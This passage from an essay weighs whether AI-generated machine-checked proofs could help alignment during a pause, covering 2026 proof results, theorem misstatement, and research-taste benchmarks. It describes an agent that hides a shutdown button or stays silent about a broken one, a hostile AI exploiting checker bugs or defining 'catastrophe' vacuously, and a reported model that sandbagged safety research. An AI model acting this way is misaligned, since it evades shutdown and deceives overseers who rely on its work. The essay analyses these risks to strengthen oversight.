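Before a theorem can help to end a pause, someone has to state the right theorem, prove it, and show that it applies to a real system. MIRI parted with its theorists largely because their work was too slow. AI has made proving much easier, and AI systems now prove in days what people had failed to prove for decades. So far AI has helped less with choosing what to prove, and a theorem that rests on a false assumption about a trained network won't apply to that network, even if the proof is correct.

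### Proofs in days

In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about polynomials. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) compares such a polynomial to a dial wired to many on-off switches. The dial always reads between 0 and 1, and each group of at most d switches adds its own amount, positive or negative, to the reading when all the switches in it are on. The conjecture says that, however many switches there are, flipping some single switch moves the reading on average by at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the variance of the reading across all settings. Aaronson and Ambainis showed that, if the conjecture is true, a quantum computer answering yes-or-no questions about random data can't get by with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

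Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, ran its research system on the conjecture, using a non-public Anthropic model. The system completed a proof on the third day, and it passed Lean's check. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone through it. Four of those experts, who had proved a special case in August, wrote a guide to the argument, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026).

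Two people had written down the exact statement 17 years earlier and proved why it mattered, so the AI did not have to find the question.

Much the same is true of that month's other famous results. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) lists AI proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of the exact exponent that governs how fast computers can multiply large matrices. Mathematicians had been asking both questions since the 1960s or earlier.

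Turning a written proof into one that a computer can check has also become fast. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. This September Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had generated in 11 days.

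Proofs about software may matter more for a pause. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that if AI made such proofs vastly cheaper, people could verify much more software.

Suppose an AI writes a proof about a library, which is a collection of code that other programs reuse. It proves that test programs built from the library, which do one thing at a time, can't crash with a memory error on any input of up to 100 bytes. Testing couldn't establish this, since there are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible inputs. But the proof doesn't cover longer inputs, programs that do several things at once, or other kinds of mistakes, such as wrong answers. A company that builds the library into its own product would also have to show that the product uses it the way the test programs do.

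Proofs like this could help to protect a model's files, though not from a thief who had an employee's password.

### A valid proof of too weak a theorem

OpenAI's work on quantum Yang–Mills theory shows how much can remain to be done after a computer has accepted a proof. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and one of the Millennium Prize problems asks mathematicians to make it rigorous. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that the pure version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The company gave the proof, including a version in Lean, to a committee of five outside experts, who withheld it from the public while they worked out what it established.

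In the committee's second statement, on 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that its members were checking whether the definitions in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They had finished by 25 November. In the fourth statement, also titled *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas and colleagues wrote that the hard question for such a problem is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction.

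Even then, the result covered only half of the prize problem. The other half, the mass gap, is to prove that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero. That half was still open on 1 December, when Antipov (2026) explained the result in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*.

OpenAI's theorem was only a little too weak, and the committee had standard definitions to compare it with. Corrigibility has no standard definition. Soares and colleagues, Carey and Everitt, Thornley, and Thorstad all define the goal differently, so a proof that meets one definition may fail another.

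A simple example shows how easily a safety theorem can be too weak. Suppose a company proves this about its agent:

Whenever an operator presses the shutdown button, the agent stops within a minute.

An agent that hides the button satisfies the statement, because nobody presses it. The company might add that the agent must never make a press less likely than it would be if the agent did nothing. That rules out hiding the button, but an agent that notices a broken button and keeps quiet still passes, because an agent that did nothing would have kept quiet too. Lean would accept a correct proof of either version.

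Misstatements are common enough in ordinary mathematics. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The statement in the code is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The post also covers 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

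If a mistake makes an attempted theorem false, as in the Fermat example, nobody can prove it, and that failure exposes the mistake. This protection can be strong. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of a kind of symmetry, now has an AI-written formal proof. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of its strangest groups. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since the theorem would be false if, for instance, a group were missing from the list.

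Safety theorems mostly lack this protection. A definition of "harm" that leaves out half the harms makes it easier to prove that a system does no harm, so a successful proof is little evidence that the definition is good. If a prover quickly proves a theorem that everyone expected to be hard, that may even be a reason to recheck the definitions.

### Choosing what to prove

Mathematicians often find the definitions harder than the proof. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes a theorem of his own that he knew was true, and knew how to prove, as soon as he conceived of it. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding the concepts that made it easy to state.

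In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) argued in March that the same is true of alignment. Africa wrote that AI was rapidly automating the technical work, so the bottleneck was turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which questions mattered. AI could suggest formal versions of a worry, Africa thought, but could not replace the people who judge whether a version captures it. Africa considered this unlikely to change within 18 months. The forecast predates the autumn's run of proofs, but those proofs mostly answered questions that people had already made precise.

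*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some direct evidence on whether AI can judge alignment research. An AI model wrote proposals for AI safety experiments. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. AI models then had to say which proposal the researchers had preferred in each of 92 pairs of proposals, all chosen because the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points. The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 60 percent right, while Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would get 77 percent.

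With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so even Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance. It judged 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions correctly, which suggests it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. A researcher choosing between rival definitions of corrigibility is also comparing answers to the same question.

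Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. But Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Skill at those tasks doesn't seem to guarantee this kind of judgement.

The human figure of 77 percent is also questionable, because it comes from pairs that Baig and colleagues selected for likely high agreement. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. *TASTE* also covers experiments rather than theorems. Still, it suggests that the field has no shared sense of good work that an AI could learn, and that letting AI choose problems now would mean relying on judgement nobody has been able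 to validate.

Studies outside AI safety support the same conclusion. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tested whether AI agents could predict which problems and methods researchers would later choose. Experts compared AI proposals that matched nothing people later did with human papers that matched none of the AI proposals. They judged the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed, so these weren't simply good ideas that people had missed. *rTaste* (2026) cites a finding that language models asked whether a proposal is sound lean strongly towards approving it. An AI reviewer with that bias would be a poor safeguard against a weak safety definition.

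AI agents do better at research when someone has already decided what to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks already measure. The agents proposed training methods and data, and the best methods significantly reduced the failures while largely preserving the models' abilities. This is progress on alignment, but the results are experimental, and the agents proved nothing about how the models would behave outside the tests.

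### Trusting a proof from an AI that nobody trusts

Some people hope to use powerful AI for alignment research even if they suspect it of working against them, because they could check its proofs by machine. Writing about software, Kleppmann made the general argument that it doesn't matter if a language model makes things up while writing a proof, because the checker rejects anything invalid and forces the model to try again.

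This is nearly right for the proof itself. Lean has had at least one bug of the kind that can let a false proof through, as Xena notes, and a capable AI might look for another. But guarding against such bugs is a small, well-defined task compared with checking a long argument in English for everything an AI could get wrong.

The AI could still prove something other than what people wanted. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (de Moura), by Lean's creator, presents a tool called Comparator that helps with this. A person writes the statement in advance and leaves gaps for the AI to fill, and the tool checks the AI's answer against that statement. In the paper's example, the person asks for a number called "large" and a proof that it is greater than 37, and the AI answers 38.

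If a safety challenge let the AI define "catastrophe", a hostile AI could choose a definition that no event would ever meet, and the rest of the proof would be easy. So people have to write the important definitions themselves, or read every one that the AI writes.

People may be able to read all the definitions in a theorem. At 100 lines an hour, an expert could read the 5,600 lines of definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups in 56 hours. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, which would take 130,000 hours at the same speed, or about 65 working years. A proof checker can verify the proof, so people only have to read the definitions. But a world model detailed enough to cover what a general AI agent might do would probably need far more definitions than any theorem in pure mathematics.

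Even when Lean has verified a theorem, the English proof that comes with it may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, point out that an AI translating a written proof into Lean succeeds as soon as Lean accepts the result. If a step in the original is wrong, the AI may replace it in the Lean version with a different step that works. They report that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't correspond to its written proof.

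Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like the other impossibility theorems, this one applies to a method that must work on every text, and people can avoid much of the difficulty by writing the definitions in Lean from the start. The certificate supports only the formal statement, so an auditor needs separate evidence for any claim in the accompanying report that goes further.

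A checker also doesn't help when an AI fails to find a proof. If a model reports that it searched for a proof and found none, or that a line of research looks hopeless, there is usually nothing to check. People could ask it to prove that the statement is false, but for many failed searches no such proof exists. An untrusted AI could therefore slow alignment research, or steer it towards harmless problems, without submitting an invalid proof. OpenAI reported in November that one of its models did worse work on safety research without disclosing it.

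### What cheap proofs could do for alignment

Some problems in alignment theory are already precise enough to give to an AI prover. One is to improve Nayebi's bound on the failures of an imperfectly trained agent. The bound grows more than elevenfold with each added round, but if the true bound grows slowly, a prover might show that in days and make the theorem far more useful. Another is to prove or refute ARC's no-coincidence conjecture about random circuits. Neither result would show that a trained network has the properties the theory needs.

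Faster proving can also help people find better definitions. Suppose a researcher proposes a definition of manipulation and wants to know whether any useful agent could avoid manipulation under that definition. Cutting the time to find a proof or counterexample from six months to three days would raise the number of attempts possible in ten years from 20 to about 1,200. But somebody has to understand each result before deciding what to try next, and if that takes a week, one researcher gets through about 520. That is still 26 times as many as before, which weakens the case that foundational work is hopelessly slow. The pace now depends on how fast people can learn from the results, and Aaronson already wonders when people will have time to digest this year's results.

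Good definitions might then arrive much sooner than MIRI's record suggests, but counting on this during a six-week pause would be a mistake. The Yang–Mills committee needed about a month to check one result against definitions that physicists had long agreed on.

### From the theorem to the network

People can misread a theorem even when its proof and definitions are fine. After PSI's announcement, a computer scientist told his 137,000 followers that quantum supremacy, in which quantum computers do what ordinary ones can't, was dead. Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of speedup, which he had already conjectured didn't exist. It doesn't affect Shor's algorithm, the best-known threat to current encryption, because that algorithm relies on data with a repeating pattern and the theorem is about random data. If a company announced a proof of corrigibility, people could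 misread it in a similar way, and more money would be at stake.

AI can do part of the work of connecting a theorem to a trained network. It can search for proofs about the network's weights, test by experiment whether the theorem's assumptions hold, and look for inputs that violate them. But a better prover would not have corrected the false assumption about internet access in OpenAI's September safety case.

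The earlier worked example gives a sense of how much each improvement is worth. There, a theorem whose proof was certainly correct cut a 20 percent risk of catastrophe to 9.9 percent, because its other premises all held with probability 0.504. Suppose instead that nobody had checked the proof by machine, and that it had a 90 percent chance of being correct:

0.20 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.504) ≈ 0.109, or about 10.9 percent.

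Machine checking therefore lowers the risk by one percentage point here. If better evidence about the network raised the probability that the assumptions hold from 0.7 to 0.95, the risk would fall from 9.9 percent to about 6.3 percent. AI provers would help most where people have a good statement but no proof, since the theorem as a whole reduces the risk from 20 percent to about 10 percent, but someone would first have to find a statement worth proving.
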